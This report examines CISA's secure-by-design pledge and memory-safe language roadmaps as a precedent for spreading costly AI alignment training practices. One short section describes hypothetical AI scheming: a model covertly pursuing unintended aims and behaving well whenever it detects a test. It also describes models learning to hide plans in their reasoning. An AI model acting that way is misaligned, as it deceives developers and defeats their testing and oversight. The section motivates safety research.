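# Secure-by-design and memory-safety campaigns as a precedent for spreading costly AI alignment training practices

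## What the campaigns asked for, and why it was costly

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the US government that helps companies and civilian agencies defend their computer systems. In April 2023, CISA, the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and seven foreign agencies began a campaign to change how companies write software. They promoted a principle called secure by design, under which a product's maker, not its customer, should bear the work of making it secure. They asked makers to ship products with the safe settings already switched on, and to move away from programming languages, chiefly C and C++, that leave room for especially dangerous mistakes in how programs use memory. Neither request was legally binding.

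Changing programming languages is the most expensive thing the campaign asked for. It takes years, and customers rarely notice it. This makes the campaign a useful precedent for getting an industry to adopt a costly safety practice, as some researchers now hope the companies that train AI models will do.

### How a memory safety vulnerability works

A running program keeps its data in memory, a long row of cells that each hold one byte. Suppose a program written in C sets aside eight bytes, called a buffer, for a user's name. The next byte records whether the user is an administrator, with 0 meaning no and any other value meaning yes. Someone types ALEXANDRA, which has nine letters. C does not check that the input fits in the buffer, so unless the programmer has written that check, the program copies all nine letters. The first eight fill the buffer. The ninth, stored as the number 65, replaces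 the 0 in the next byte, and the program then treats the user as an administrator.

This mistake is a buffer overflow, a common memory safety vulnerability, meaning a security flaw in which a program reads or writes memory it should not. Attackers can do far worse with it than promote themselves. A program keeps in memory the address of the instruction it will go to next, and an attacker who overwrites that address can redirect the program to other instructions. In the worst case, according to the NSA's *Software Memory Safety* (2023), a single carefully chosen input gives the attacker control of the whole system.

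A memory-safe language, such as Rust, Go or Java, stops the overflow with a bounds check. The program stores the buffer's length and, before each write to position *i*, checks that 0 ≤ *i* < 8. The nine letters would go to positions 0 through 8, so the last write fails the check and the program halts with an error. The bug is still there, and a long name can still crash the program, but it can no longer make anyone an administrator.

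Bounds checks do not stop a program from using the address of memory that has already been freed. Microsoft's *We need a safer systems programming language* (2019) describes a case in the Edge browser, which took the address of a JavaScript object's buffer, ran more JavaScript that could free the buffer, and then used the old address. Programmers call this "use after free". Most memory-safe languages prevent it with garbage collection, which automatically frees memory only when nothing refers to it any longer. Rust relies on ownership rules instead. Each piece of data has one owner, and its memory is freed when the owner goes out of use. Other code can borrow a reference to the data, but the compiler, the tool that turns source code into a runnable program, rejects any program in which the reference could outlast the data. It also rejects any program in which one part could change the data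 while another still holds a borrowed reference. These checks happen before the program runs, so they do not slow it down.

The protection is incomplete, because most memory-safe languages let programmers bypass the rules for tasks that need it, and programs written in them often call older libraries written in C. Some languages require programmers to label unsafe code explicitly, and the NSA points out that reviewers then at least know where to look.

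### The 70 percent figure

Nearly every argument for memory-safe languages starts from the share of vulnerabilities that are memory safety issues, which Microsoft and Chromium both put at around 70%. Microsoft's *A proactive approach to more secure code* (July 2019) reported that memory safety issues made up about 70% of the vulnerabilities to which the company assigned a CVE, the public record of an individual vulnerability, each year. Matt Miller had presented the finding earlier that year at BlueHat IL, a security conference, with data from 2006 to 2018. Chromium is the open-source project on which Google builds its Chrome browser. Its *Memory safety* reports an analysis of 912 bugs of high or critical severity dating from 2015 onward, which found that around 70% were memory safety problems and that half of those memory safety problems were use-after-free bugs. Google's *An update on memory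 safety in Chrome* (2021) dates that result to 2020.

*The Urgent Need for Memory Safety in Software Products*, which Bob Lord wrote while he was a senior technical adviser at CISA, cites these numbers and two others. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found in one analysis that 32 of 34 critical or high-severity bugs were related to memory. Google's Project Zero team looked at 58 vulnerabilities that attackers exploited in a single year before the software's makers knew of them, and 39 (67%) were memory corruption.

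The popular version, "70% of serious vulnerabilities", leaves out some differences between the counts. Microsoft counted every vulnerability that received a CVE, while Chromium counted only severe ones. Both organizations maintain very large C and C++ codebases, so their percentages are a poor guide to, for instance, a Java web application, where this kind of flaw is rare. The Project Zero count comes closest of the four to measuring harm because it covers flaws that attackers used, but 58 cases is a small sample.

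The steadiness of Microsoft's figure mattered as much to the campaigners as its size. It hardly moved during those years, although the company spent heavily on code review, developer training, static analysis (tools that inspect source code without running it) and fuzzing (feeding a program masses of strange input until it crashes). These measures plainly did not remove the problem, though there might have been many more flaws without them. Chromium had gone furthest with sandboxing, which runs parts of the browser in separate processes so that a flaw in one cannot reach the rest. Its engineers said this defense was near its limit, because every extra process uses memory and phones can run only so many. They concluded that preventing the bugs at the source now took fewer resources than any other way of staying ahead of attackers.

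Memory safety vulnerabilities are a vulnerability class, a family of flaws with one root cause. The technical appeal of treating them as a class is that a single engineering change can remove them together, whereas a software maker that fixes overflows one at a time will never finish.

### What a maker has to pay

The largest obstacle is the code that already exists. *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* (2025), a column by 21 co-authors from universities and industry, estimates that the world has several billion lines of C and C++ and judges that replacing them all is probably impossible in practice. Even Java, JavaScript and Python often run on components written in C or C++. A realistic plan is therefore to write new code in a memory-safe language and replace old code only where the danger is greatest.

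That leaves the maker with two languages in one product. The old and new code have to exchange data, the safe language's compiler cannot check the C++ side, and engineers must write and maintain the code that connects the two languages. Chromium described two options. Its developers could keep C++ but restrict it severely, with bounds checks, garbage collection and perhaps a ban on raw pointers, and accept some loss of speed. Or they could add a language that does most of its checking at compile time, which would lose less speed but require the connecting code.

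Programmers also have to learn the new language, and while they learn, they work more slowly and make beginners' mistakes. The NSA observed that new hires who already know the language must instead learn the existing code and the field in which it operates. With the strictest languages, just getting a program to compile can take considerable work.

For a long time, the decisive objection to memory-safe languages was performance. A bounds check takes a little time at every access, and garbage collection takes more. The lowest layers of a system, such as the operating system kernel and the networking code, generally cannot use a garbage collector, so their programmers stayed with C and C++ after most others had moved on. Rust, which reached version 1.0 in 2015, weakened this objection by offering memory safety at speeds comparable to C and C++. The speed comparison was never quite fair to the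 safe languages, since a careful C programmer who adds the missing checks by hand slows the program down in much the same way.

The 21 co-authors give most weight to opportunity cost. Engineers who rewrite working code are not building the features that customers ask for, while a competitor's engineers may be. Customers see nothing new in the rewritten product.

Moving to a memory-safe language also brings savings later. Code in such a language stays memory-safe without further effort, whereas the older defenses need constant upkeep. The Australian Cyber Security Centre expected migration to bring long-term benefits, and noted that customers also spend heavily on patching and responding to incidents. But the software maker pays at the start and waits years for its share of the savings, while part goes to its customers. The difficulties remained in June 2025, when CISA and the NSA announced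 a joint guide in *New Guidance Released Reducing Memory Related Vulnerabilities* (2025). The guide dealt largely with obstacles to adoption and ways around them. *NSA and CISA Urge Adoption of Memory Safe Languages for Safety*, Infosecurity Magazine's article on the guide, still listed performance and compatibility with older code among the concerns.

### Why makers underinvest

Buyers tend not to pay for safer software, and makers tend not to compete to supply it, even when it is worth its price. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) explains why, using an example from the economist George Akerlof. A town has 50 good used cars for sale, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which cars are good. Buyers might offer the average value, $1,500, but no owner of a good car will sell at that price. Only lemons stay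 on the market, and the price drops to about $1,000.

Software buyers can compare features and prices, but they cannot see how a product handles memory, and they have no particular reason to believe the maker's assurances. Often the maker does not know how secure its product is either. A company that spends three years on a rewrite will therefore struggle to charge more for the result. Customers reward the company that arrives first with the most features. Anderson and Moore noted that firms building a dominant platform commonly ignore security until they have captured the market.

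Insecure software also harms people other than its maker. Anderson and Moore likened insecure machines on the internet to air pollution, because those who connect them do not bear the full consequences. When a flaw lets criminals into a hospital's network, the hospital and its patients suffer, while the company that wrote the faulty code has usually disclaimed responsibility in the contract. The White House's *National Cybersecurity Strategy* (2023) criticized makers with market power for this, and added that markets often reward those who introduce vulnerable products. The 21 co-authors concede that a maker that does nothing can truthfully say in its defense that it follows current industry practice.

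Safe practices can still spread without outside pressure. Anderson and Moore themselves gave two examples, the security protocols SSH and IPsec, which caught on because each firm that installed them benefited at once, whatever other firms did. Memory safety is partly like this. Chromium's engineers found that many of the bugs that only crash the browser have the same root causes as the security bugs, so a maker that switches to a memory-safe language should get a more stable product even if no rival follows. The amount of outside pressure a practice needs depends a good deal on how much each adopter gains regardless of what others do.

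### The opening moves

The NSA was first, publishing guidance on November 10, 2022. It advised organizations to consider moving from C and C++ to a memory-safe language where possible, and also to use hardening tools, since no language removes every flaw. The guidance was technical and included little about why software makers had ignored similar advice for decades.

In March 2023, the White House published a strategy that addressed the incentives. It proposed a law to stop software makers with market power from disclaiming all liability by contract, with a safe harbor from liability for companies that develop and maintain their software securely. The White House also promised to use federal purchasing to reward security and to invest in memory-safe languages. The liability proposal was the strongest of these measures, but it needed an act of Congress.

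The campaign's founding document, CISA's *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), appeared six weeks later. The ten agencies behind it said that makers should take ownership of their customers' security, be radically transparent about it, and put senior executives in charge of achieving it. Memory-safe languages came first among the recommended practices. The agencies accepted that fuzzing and similar defenses help with old code but said they were not enough to make a product secure by design. They asked each maker for a written roadmap and for complete vulnerability records, including the root cause of each flaw. They also warned readers not to hold a high number of CVEs against a company, because a company that looks harder finds more. They acknowledged that these practices might raise development costs but predicted lower maintenance and patching costs in the long run.

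CISA and its partners, by then eighteen agencies, issued a revised *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* in October 2023 after hearing from hundreds of individuals, companies and trade associations. They conceded that smaller software makers might struggle with many of the suggestions. They urged makers to publish evidence that would persuade a skeptical customer, and urged customers to ask their suppliers hard questions. Both requests were meant to reduce the lemons problem. In *Building a Secure by Design Ecosystem*, written when she was CISA's director, Jen Easterly compared the effort to the fight for safer cars in the 1960s and granted that making software safer "isn't easy or cheap". By then, more than 250 companies had signed a voluntary pledge that CISA had introduced.

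The October revision also applied the three principles to makers of AI systems and models. The agencies meant ordinary security, which is protecting a system against outside attackers.

### Scheming and alignment training practices

A different worry is that an AI model might scheme, meaning that it covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply. Developers train a model by adjusting it over a vast number of examples and rewarding the outputs they prefer, rather than writing its behavior line by line, so they cannot be certain what aims it ends up with. A scheming model might behave well whenever it detected a test, so good test results would be weak evidence that it was safe. An alignment training practice is a choice about how to train a model that is meant to make scheming or similar misbehavior less likely. One example is not penalizing a model for what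 it writes in its visible reasoning, on the theory that penalties would teach it to hide its plans rather than abandon them.

Practices of this kind have an adoption cost, meaning the money, time, performance or capability that a developer gives up by adopting them. A developer might accept that cost because it fears what a scheming model could do inside its own systems, or because it expects customers and regulators to ask for the practice eventually. A rival that does not adopt the practice may release a more capable model sooner. Customers would find it hard to tell which model was less likely to scheme, and much of the damage from a scheming model would fall on people who had no part in training it. Software makers faced similar incentives when CISA asked them to give up C and C++. The lessons of the software record for spreading alignment training practices depend on whether requests,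 pledges, purchasing conditions or public criticism led makers to accept a cost that their rivals could avoid, and whether the makers kept accepting it once the pressure eased.

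## The Secure by Design pledge

For its first year, the campaign addressed software makers in general. Then, on May 8, 2024, 68 companies signed CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* at the RSA Conference, a large annual security industry gathering. The pledge has seven goals, and each company has one year from the date it signs to work towards them.

The pledge is not legally binding, and signers commit only to "a good-faith effort to work towards the goals". A company should publicly document any measurable progress on a goal within the year. If it makes none, it is only encouraged to tell CISA, privately if it prefers, what it tried and what got in the way. The pledge covers software sold to businesses and other organizations, including cloud services. It leaves out physical devices and consumer products, though their makers may take part.

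| Goal | What a signer works towards | Evidence that CISA suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-factor authentication | More customers logging in with a second proof of identity besides a password | Adoption statistics, or a blog post on where the maker has switched it on by default |
| Default passwords | Fewer products that ship with the same password on every copy | A count of such products over time, or a blog post on phasing them out |
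| Vulnerability classes | Fewer flaws in one or more classes that the signer picks | An analysis of root causes over time, or a published roadmap |
| Security patches | More customers running up-to-date versions | The share of users on each version, or a blog post on steps taken |
| Disclosure policy | A public policy that lets outsiders test products without fear of a lawsuit | The policy itself |
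| Vulnerability records | Prompt CVEs for serious flaws, each with its root cause and the product affected | The completed records |
| Evidence of intrusions | Logs that show customers what an intruder did | The maker's policy on logs, or a roadmap for better ones |

Signers decide how to meet each goal and how to demonstrate it. They can begin with a few products and publish a plan for the others.

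Memory safety is an optional part of the third goal. A signer may instead choose to address SQL injection, a vulnerability class in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the program runs them. The standard remedy is to send the typed text to the database separately from the command. Doing that throughout a large old product is tedious, but nobody has to learn a new programming language. A company could therefore keep the pledge without changing any of its C or C++ code. A company that did choose memory safety could show progress by publishing a memory safety roadmap before it had replaced any code.

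Some of the other goals do cost money. CISA wants the basic version of a product to include logs and single sign-on, which lets employees reach many products through one company login. A maker that charges extra for these features would lose that income. Still, CISA asked for much less in the pledge than the rewriting it had put first in its guidance a year earlier, so a long list of signers is weak evidence that companies will accept the cost of rewriting.

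### How companies shaped the text

Industry helped write the pledge. Jim Richberg, head of cyber policy at the security company Fortinet, described the process at the House Committee on Homeland Security's December 2024 hearing on the campaign (*Design vs. Default*, 2025). He said CISA's 2023 papers had set out the idea but gave manufacturers no roadmap they could act on. CISA then worked with the council that represents the IT sector to the agency, and the council asked Richberg to help lead the collaboration. The drafters looked for goals that a small business could achieve and that still left large companies something to improve. They agreed on what signers should accomplish and let each signer choose how.

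Schwartz and O'Grady, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy in *CISA Promotes Secure by Design Principles with Industry Pledge*, report that a second industry group, the Cybersecurity Coalition, worked with CISA after the pledge's initial release and was happy that the agency took industry's feedback. Neither they nor Richberg list the changes that companies obtained, so it is hard to tell how much firmer the earliest draft was. According to HSToday's *The U.S. Government Is Asking Big Tech to Promise Better Cybersecurity*, a partial reprint of a WIRED story, the version that WIRED obtained before the launch already asked only for a "good-faith effort", so the pledge's softest phrase was not a last-minute concession.

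Six months into the pledge, Jack Cable, a senior technical adviser at CISA who helped lead the work, said openly in an interview with The Record (*CISA's Jack Cable on secure-by-design pledge progress*) that the pledge could succeed only if CISA thought it ambitious enough and companies felt comfortable committing to it. A regulator that consults industry can still impose a rule that companies dislike, but CISA had no such power here. It would have lost the signatures that made the pledge worth announcing if it had included any goal that the large companies refused.

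### Who signed

The list grew quickly. An early copy of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers* has 183 names. By Cable's interview in late October 2024, there were 248, so 180 companies had joined in under six months. A fuller list from CISA has 267.

Many of the 267 signers sell security products, and for them a public commitment to security is also good advertising. The list also includes Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Cisco, IBM, Salesforce, Okta and several small makers of school software. Oracle and SAP, two of the largest sellers of business software, are not on it.

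Makers of industrial equipment mostly stayed away. Shane Fry, chief technology officer of RunSafe Security, told the House Committee on Homeland Security that none of the major manufacturers for critical infrastructure (such as power, water and transport) had signed, and blamed the pledge's exclusion of physical products. His claim was slightly overstated or soon out of date, since the 267 signatories include Xylem, a large maker of water equipment. RunSafe also has a commercial interest, because it sells software protection for such devices. But Katell Thielemann, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, made the same complaint when the pledge came out, objecting that software now runs inside physical products from cars to the electrical grid. *CISA Secure by Design pledge endorsed by dozens of major tech* (McKay, 2024) also reports that Thielemann doubted the pledge would change the industry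 or drive the main decisions of security chiefs at the companies that signed.

### New work and old work

Signers announced many improvements after May 2024, but it is hard to tell which ones the pledge caused. CISA made this harder by inviting companies that already met a goal to describe publicly how they did so. The invitation was sensible because it gave other companies examples to copy, but it also means a progress report can consist entirely of improvements made before the pledge.

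Google's account mostly describes substantial work that it would have done without CISA's pledge. Heather Adkins, its vice president of security engineering, told the House committee that the company had practiced secure by design for over 20 years, "long before we called it that". In 2010 Google launched its Authenticator app and began paying outsiders who found flaws in its products. By December 2024 it had paid 18,500 of these rewards, totaling nearly $59 million.

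Fortinet has a better claim to having done something new. The Record reported that Fortinet had begun requiring customers to receive automatic security updates, which closely matches the pledge's goal on patches. According to Richberg, Fortinet makes more than half of the firewalls sold worldwide, so the change could affect many networks.

Microsoft told its business customers to turn on multi-factor authentication by October 15, 2024, five months after the pledge's launch. It also committed to filing CVEs for all vulnerabilities in its cloud products, including those that require no action from customers. This went further than the pledge, which requires CVEs only for serious flaws that customers must patch or that attackers are already exploiting. But Microsoft was also overhauling its security at the time, after intruders read customers' email in 2023, and nobody outside the company can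 separate the pledge's effect from that of the breach.

RunSafe is the only witness company that credited the pledge directly. Fry said the pledge had sped up the company's plans to be more public about its security. Since signing, RunSafe had begun generating a list of the components in each release (a software bill of materials) and planned to publish these lists, though the pledge's seven goals do not include them. RunSafe had also moved its own code to Rust, which took about six months including testing. Fry attributed the move to the company's sense of obligation as a security firm and did not mention the pledge as a reason.

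In June 2025, CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* web page linked to 15 titled posts from six companies and listed four more companies by name only. Seven of the 15 titles concern passwords, passkeys (a sign-in method that replaces the password) or multi-factor authentication. AWS, for instance, added passkeys as a second factor and extended its requirements to use a second factor. Snowflake, which stores and analyzes data for other companies, said it would block password-only logins by November 2025. Only one title, from the internet services company Cloudflare, is about reducing vulnerability classes. Some of the more general posts may also cover that goal, but the signers evidently found it easier to report on logins.

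When asked which of the goals was hardest, Adkins chose the one on vulnerability classes, because a company has to change how its developers work and also depends on outside code that it does not control. Companies had told Fry that parts of secure by design would take them 8 to 15 years or more, but a one-year pledge draws attention to work that a company can finish in a year.

### Why the report counts are not a compliance rate

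Two percentages give a misleading picture of how many signers kept their word. At six months, Cable said that "maybe 15 or so" reports were concrete and showed measurable progress, which is 6 percent of 248 signers. In June 2025, CISA's progress page listed 10 companies, which is under 4 percent of 267 signers.

Cable spoke before any signer's year had ended. The 68 launch signers had until May 8, 2025, and the other 180 had longer. Cable also counted reports that met a certain standard, and some companies publish several. The 15 titled posts on the progress page came from six companies, so 15 reports could represent far fewer than 15 signers.

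By June 2025 the deadline had passed for the launch signers, but probably not for most of the others. If all ten companies on the page had signed at launch, they would make up 15 percent of that first group. Even this figure underestimates how many companies reported, because the page was incomplete. It omitted Google, which had published a long paper on its commitment to secure by design in 2024 and whose work Cable had singled out for praise. It also omitted the security company Sophos, although ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge* describes a progress update that Sophos gave its customers.

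The page is just as likely to overstate a company's progress. A company was listed for publishing something, even if it concerned only one of the seven goals. Both of Snowflake's posts were about passwords. CISA stated on the page that a listing was not a judgment of any product's security.

The wording of the pledge is a more basic obstacle to measuring compliance. A company that tried in good faith has kept its promise even if it made no measurable progress and published nothing. Outsiders cannot distinguish such a company from one that signed and did nothing, so even a complete count of published reports would not give the share of signers that complied.

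At most, the numbers show that public reporting was patchy. A year after the launch, the agency that ran the pledge could cite reports from ten companies, including several of the largest signers.

### No verification and no delisting

CISA states on the pledge's page that it neither enforces the pledge nor checks whether signers adhere to it. CIO Dive wrote at the launch that it was unclear how willing the companies would be to follow through. But Cable planned to hold them to account through publicity.

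The Record asked whether CISA would remove companies that treated the Secure by Design pledge as marketing. Cable said it would not, because customers and the public should be able to see who had failed to follow through. A web page would link to each company's reports, so anyone could see if a company had published nothing after a year.

The idea is reasonable, since a blank beside a company's name may embarrass it, while a company missing from the list is soon forgotten. But it works only if the page is complete and readers know when each company's year is up. The progress page left out some companies that had reported, so a missing name didn't show that a company had failed to report. The page also listed only companies with something to show, so it had no blanks. CISA's list of signers doesn't give the dates they signed. To find the laggards, a customer would have had to compare the two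 lists, find out when each company signed, and search each company's website.

For the second part, CISA planned to find a civil-society organization to give an independent view of the signers' progress "or lack thereof". Cable said this was partly because CISA was short of staff, but mainly because it objected in principle to both convening the companies and judging whether they had done enough. Those roles conflict because companies speak less freely to an agency that is about to grade them, and the agency has reason to be lenient when it needs their goodwill.

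CISA also intended to publish its own reports, which would have combined the lessons from companies' posts with data on disclosure policies and CVEs, the two goals that anyone can check from public records. No single source of data covered default passwords or vulnerability classes, so CISA would have to rely on what companies chose to publish. Reducing vulnerability classes, the goal closest to memory safety, was therefore among the hardest to verify, as well as among the hardest to achieve.

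The web page of company reports appeared, but the other two checks apparently did not. CISA's page for the pledge directs readers to the signers, their progress reports and their statements of support, but not to any outside evaluation or CISA report on overall progress. Cable had also mentioned a tougher second year, in which signers would have to eliminate some of the "bad practices" the government had recently listed, but CISA's published pledge contains no such requirement.

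This left customers to do the checking. *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal*, by the security consultancy Bright Defense, sensibly advises buyers to treat a signature as a reason to start asking questions and to request evidence for the particular product they are buying. But signing required very little of a company, so careful and careless makers could both do it, and a signature could not do much to solve the lemons problem.

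### The case for reachable goals

The pledge's defenders point out that CISA could not compel anyone. Andrew Garbarino, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said that the initiative "has worked because it has been voluntary" and that companies would stop collaborating if the government forced requirements on them that they could not meet. On this view, the pledge should be compared with another year of guidance that named no companies, since a binding rule was not an option. By that standard it did well, because it obtained a public promise from the world's largest cloud providers that customers could quote back to them.

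Cable said that companies would not transform everything overnight, and claimed only that the pledge was helping them make incremental improvements faster than before. As evidence, Cable pointed to the detail in the better reports, some of which gave the percentage of users who had adopted automatic updates or multi-factor authentication. Few companies had to publish such figures, and once a figure is public, customers can ask about it again the next year.

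The defenders' most interesting evidence comes from the monthly meetings that CISA held for signers from July 2024. Each covered one goal, and about two companies presented what they had done to an audience of around 150. The meetings followed the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. The aim was for technical staff to speak candidly to one another. Cable thought the discussions of CVEs were changing the industry's norms. Cloud providers had traditionally seen little need to file a CVE for a flaw they could fix themselves, but several companies were now committing to do so.

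Meetings like these make a practice easier to adopt, because a company that has already switched on multi-factor authentication for its customers can tell other companies which customers will complain and how to respond. They help more with practices that companies are willing to adopt but unsure how to carry out than with practices that companies understand but consider too expensive. Outsiders can't easily judge how much the meetings achieved, because the rule that made people candid also kept the results private, and the favorable account comes from an official who ran them.

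Srinivas Mukkamala, a former chief product officer of the software company Ivanti, was the hearing's sharpest critic. "We can't afford good faith in safety," Mukkamala wrote, and asked for a catalog of the products each company's pledge covered, a clear timeline, and legal liability for software makers. Mukkamala also reminded the committee that the Department of Homeland Security had begun a voluntary program called Build Security In in 2005. Software vendors said then that they would follow it, and 20 years later the government was asking them for much the same thing. The earlier program shows how easily the industry can agree with the principle without changing what it does, but it does not prove that the pledge would fail, especially as the pledge put companies' names on a public list.

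Richberg supported the pledge but thought it would succeed only if the market came to value it. Few of the executives Richberg met at major companies had heard of secure by design, though nearly all were willing to consider it in purchasing. By December 2024 a customer could probably find a signer in most major categories of software, but Richberg's account suggests that customers had hardly begun to favor signers. If customers did favor them, a company might gain from signing and lose from being caught breaking the pledge, and this kind of private benefit lets a practice spread without a mandate.

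### After the program's leaders left

The people who ran the campaign left CISA before the first signers' year was up. Easterly left in January 2025, when the administration changed. Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who had led the secure by design initiative together, left in April. CISA has since marked its announcement of the launch as archived content, which may be routine.

Their departure mattered more than it would have in a regulatory program. A regulation remains in force after the officials who wrote it leave, and repealing it requires a formal process. The pledge depended on people to call companies, run the meetings, ask for reports and find an outside evaluator. The new leadership could let this work lapse without announcing any decision.

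Industry views in these months were mixed. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for makers of business software, had welcomed the pledge at its launch. BSA (2024) said the pledge would "further elevate the conversation on secure software". But on March 6, 2025, its chief executive, Victoria Espinel, sent a critical letter to Kristi Noem, the new secretary of homeland security, whose department includes CISA. Nickel (2025), in *BSA Sends Letter to DHS Secretary on Cybersecurity Concerns and Recommendations*, reports that the letter faulted CISA for producing "guidance of limited value" and objected to the pressure on companies to follow it. According to Friedman (2025), in *BSA Raises Concerns to DHS Secretary Over CISA Guidance*, Espinel wanted the agency to focus on operational work, such as protecting federal networks and sharing information about threats.

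Four days after the letter, BSA's *A Clearer Path to Cyber Resilience* (2025) called on the administration to end "quasi-regulatory actions" in cybersecurity, meaning measures that impose new requirements without formal rulemaking, which includes public notice and comment. Its example was the government's attestation form, on which federal suppliers state that they follow certain development practices. BSA did not mention the pledge. In April, after the program's leaders had left, BSA urged CISA to keep secure by design as a key priority (Livesay, 2025, *BSA Expresses Support for CISA Secure-By-Design Approach*).

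These statements are consistent if BSA's concern was obligation. It supported secure by design as a principle that companies apply in their own way, and resisted once a company could lose sales or face official pressure for not complying. BSA had a fair procedural point, because rulemaking gives affected companies a chance to object and requires the agency to justify itself. But a voluntary program cannot get companies to do anything expensive if it becomes unwelcome as soon as it puts pressure on them. Espinel also complained in the letter that CISA had failed to engage meaningfully with industry experts. That is hard to reconcile with Richberg's description of how the pledge came about, though the letter was about CISA's guidance in general.

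Zabierek and Lord resumed the work outside government, launching a nonprofit called the Software Safety Institute on November 9, 2026. In *Introducing the Software Safety Institute*, Zabierek and Lord (2026) say it will measure the state of software security, try to change the market forces and policy incentives behind it, and raise the public's expectations of what software makers owe their customers. They propose no new pledge. Their diagnosis of the industry's incentives is the same as in the 2023 campaign, but they add that AI tools are now finding flaws that have sat in finished products for years, and that these belong to the same classes that topped lists of software flaws 20 years ago.

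Putting measurement first addresses what the pledge most lacked, as does one of the institute's first pieces of work, a response to the National Institute of Standards and Technology. That federal agency maintains the National Vulnerability Database, which builds on CVE records, and had asked how to modernize it. Zabierek and Lord, with Nick Leiserson of the Institute for Security and Technology, argued that the main problem is that nobody is accountable for the quality of records when they are first created, rather than the capacity to process them. They recommended four structural changes that would make software makers responsible for that quality. Under the pledge, signers had promised to work towards complete records with accurate root causes. With such records, an outsider could check whether a maker's memory safety vulnerabilities were declining without waiting for the maker to publish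 a blog post.

An independent body can criticize companies more freely than CISA could because it does not need them to keep attending its meetings, but it has less to offer them and no official standing. The institute depends on donations and is looking for partners among organizations that buy, build or study software. Its founders have not yet said which products they will measure or how.

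## Published memory safety roadmaps and the January 2026 date

On December 6, 2023, five months before the pledge, eight agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *The Case for Memory Safe Roadmaps* (NSA, *U.S. and International Partners Issue Recommendations to Secure Software Products*, 2023). They asked every software maker to write and publish a plan for removing memory safety vulnerabilities from its products. This request dealt with C and C++ directly, because a maker of C++ products could hardly write an honest roadmap without deciding what to do about its C++. Signers of the later pledge could pick an easier vulnerability class instead.

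### What a roadmap contains

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners wanted developers and support staff to write the plan, and the company to publicly name a business executive who would lead it, answer for it, and find the staff and money. Usually only an executive can put rewriting code ahead of the features that customers want.

The agencies listed six elements:

- phases with dates and outcomes, such as choosing a language, trying it on one component, finding the most dangerous old code and rewriting it
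- a date after which the company will write new code only in a memory-safe language
- time for developers to learn the language and its tools
- a plan for the outside libraries, often open-source and written in C or C++, that the product depends on
- regular updates, perhaps every three or six months, ideally with an account of what went badly
- a commitment to give every CVE a CWE, the standard label for its root cause

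The date for new code is the easiest of these to hold a company to, because it is a single public date. Meeting it also stops the stock of unsafe code from growing, and may be enough to achieve most of the benefit. *A practical guide to transitioning to MSLs* argues that moving only new code to memory-safe languages can improve security dramatically.

The agencies advised starting with small, new, low-risk projects, so that a team's early mistakes do little harm. Next, the team might replace one self-contained component, run the old and new versions side by side, and retire the old one when the outputs consistently match. Once the team is skilled enough, it should turn to the code that attackers are most likely to reach or most want to control, such as code that handles files from users, opens network connections, checks logins or stores secret keys. Where a team can't replace an old program,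 it can write a memory-safe wrapper that checks every input before passing it on.

The agencies set no deadline and let each manufacturer choose its own dates. They admitted that moving to memory-safe languages would take years and significant investment, and that these languages were less available for small devices and industrial equipment.

### How much code is memory-unsafe

Six months later, *Exploring Memory Safety in Critical Open Source Projects* (2024), by CISA and three partner agencies, measured how much critical open-source code is written in memory-unsafe languages. Analysts took 172 projects from a list of critical open-source software and used a tool to count the lines in each language. They classed C, C++, assembly and a few others as memory-unsafe. Fifty-two percent of the projects contained some code in those languages, which made up 55 percent of the roughly 315 million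 lines in all the projects.

Both figures need careful reading because a project counted as containing memory-unsafe code if it had a single line of it, even in a test that never reaches users. One project, packaging, was counted because of six lines of C in a test file. The median project had only 25 unsafe lines, and unsafe code exceeded a quarter of the code in only 59 projects, about a third of the total.

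The share of lines is skewed in a different way, by a few very large repositories. The list includes the Linux kernel and three other repositories (kvm, linux-yocto and linux-yocto-contrib) that are largely copies of it. Together the four account for more than half of the unsafe lines in the study. Counting the kernel once would lower the share from 55 to about 43 percent, which is still a lot of code in software that other software depends on.

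Analysts also examined the dependencies of three projects that appeared almost entirely memory-safe. Ansible, a tool for managing computers, had no memory-unsafe code of its own, but its eight dependencies added about 19,000 unsafe lines. Home Assistant, which controls household devices, also had none of its own, but its dependencies added 44,000. Distribution had 10,000 unsafe lines on its own and 227,000 with its 283 dependencies. Most of the unsafe code in these dependencies handles tasks such as encryption, compression and graphics. A company that writes only Python may therefore still need the part of a roadmap that covers outside libraries.

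### The request hardens

In October 2024, CISA and the FBI set a deadline for memory safety roadmaps and took a much harsher tone. *Product Security Bad Practices* (2024) listed ten things that software makers should stop doing, especially in software for critical infrastructure, and put the use of memory-unsafe languages first. The agencies wrote that failing to publish a roadmap by January 1, 2026 for an existing product in such a language was "dangerous and significantly elevates risk to national security". They used the same words about products that ship with default passwords, which was severe for a missing document because a default password can let an intruder in immediately.

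They also wanted makers to show that their roadmaps would significantly reduce memory safety vulnerabilities, starting with priority code such as network-facing components, and that they were making a reasonable effort to follow them. Products whose support would end before 2030 were exempt, so makers didn't have to plan memory safety work on software they were about to retire.

January 2026 was the deadline for a memory safety roadmap, and nobody had to replace any code in existing products by then. Some readers took it as a deadline for abandoning C and C++, as in TechRepublic's headline *Software Makers Encouraged to Stop Using C/C++ by 2026*. The agencies did object to starting new product lines in either language when a memory-safe alternative was readily available, but that objection applied immediately.

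CISA received 78 public comments and issued a revision in January 2025. CISA and FBI's *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025) moved the date from the sentence about danger to the recommended action, publishing a roadmap "by the end of 2025". Read literally, this made the warning stricter, because lacking a roadmap was now already dangerous. But the agencies also newly acknowledged that migration takes significant time and resources. They suggested that a company could write new components in a memory-safe language, protect its old code with hardware or compiler controls, and rewrite the riskiest parts over time. They kept the exemption for products near retirement and clarified that the guidance covered software in industrial and embedded equipment, which the pledge had left out.

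Both versions were explicitly voluntary and non-binding, and CISA (2025) repeated the word "voluntary" when it announced the revision. No maker had to file a roadmap with the government or explain why it had none.

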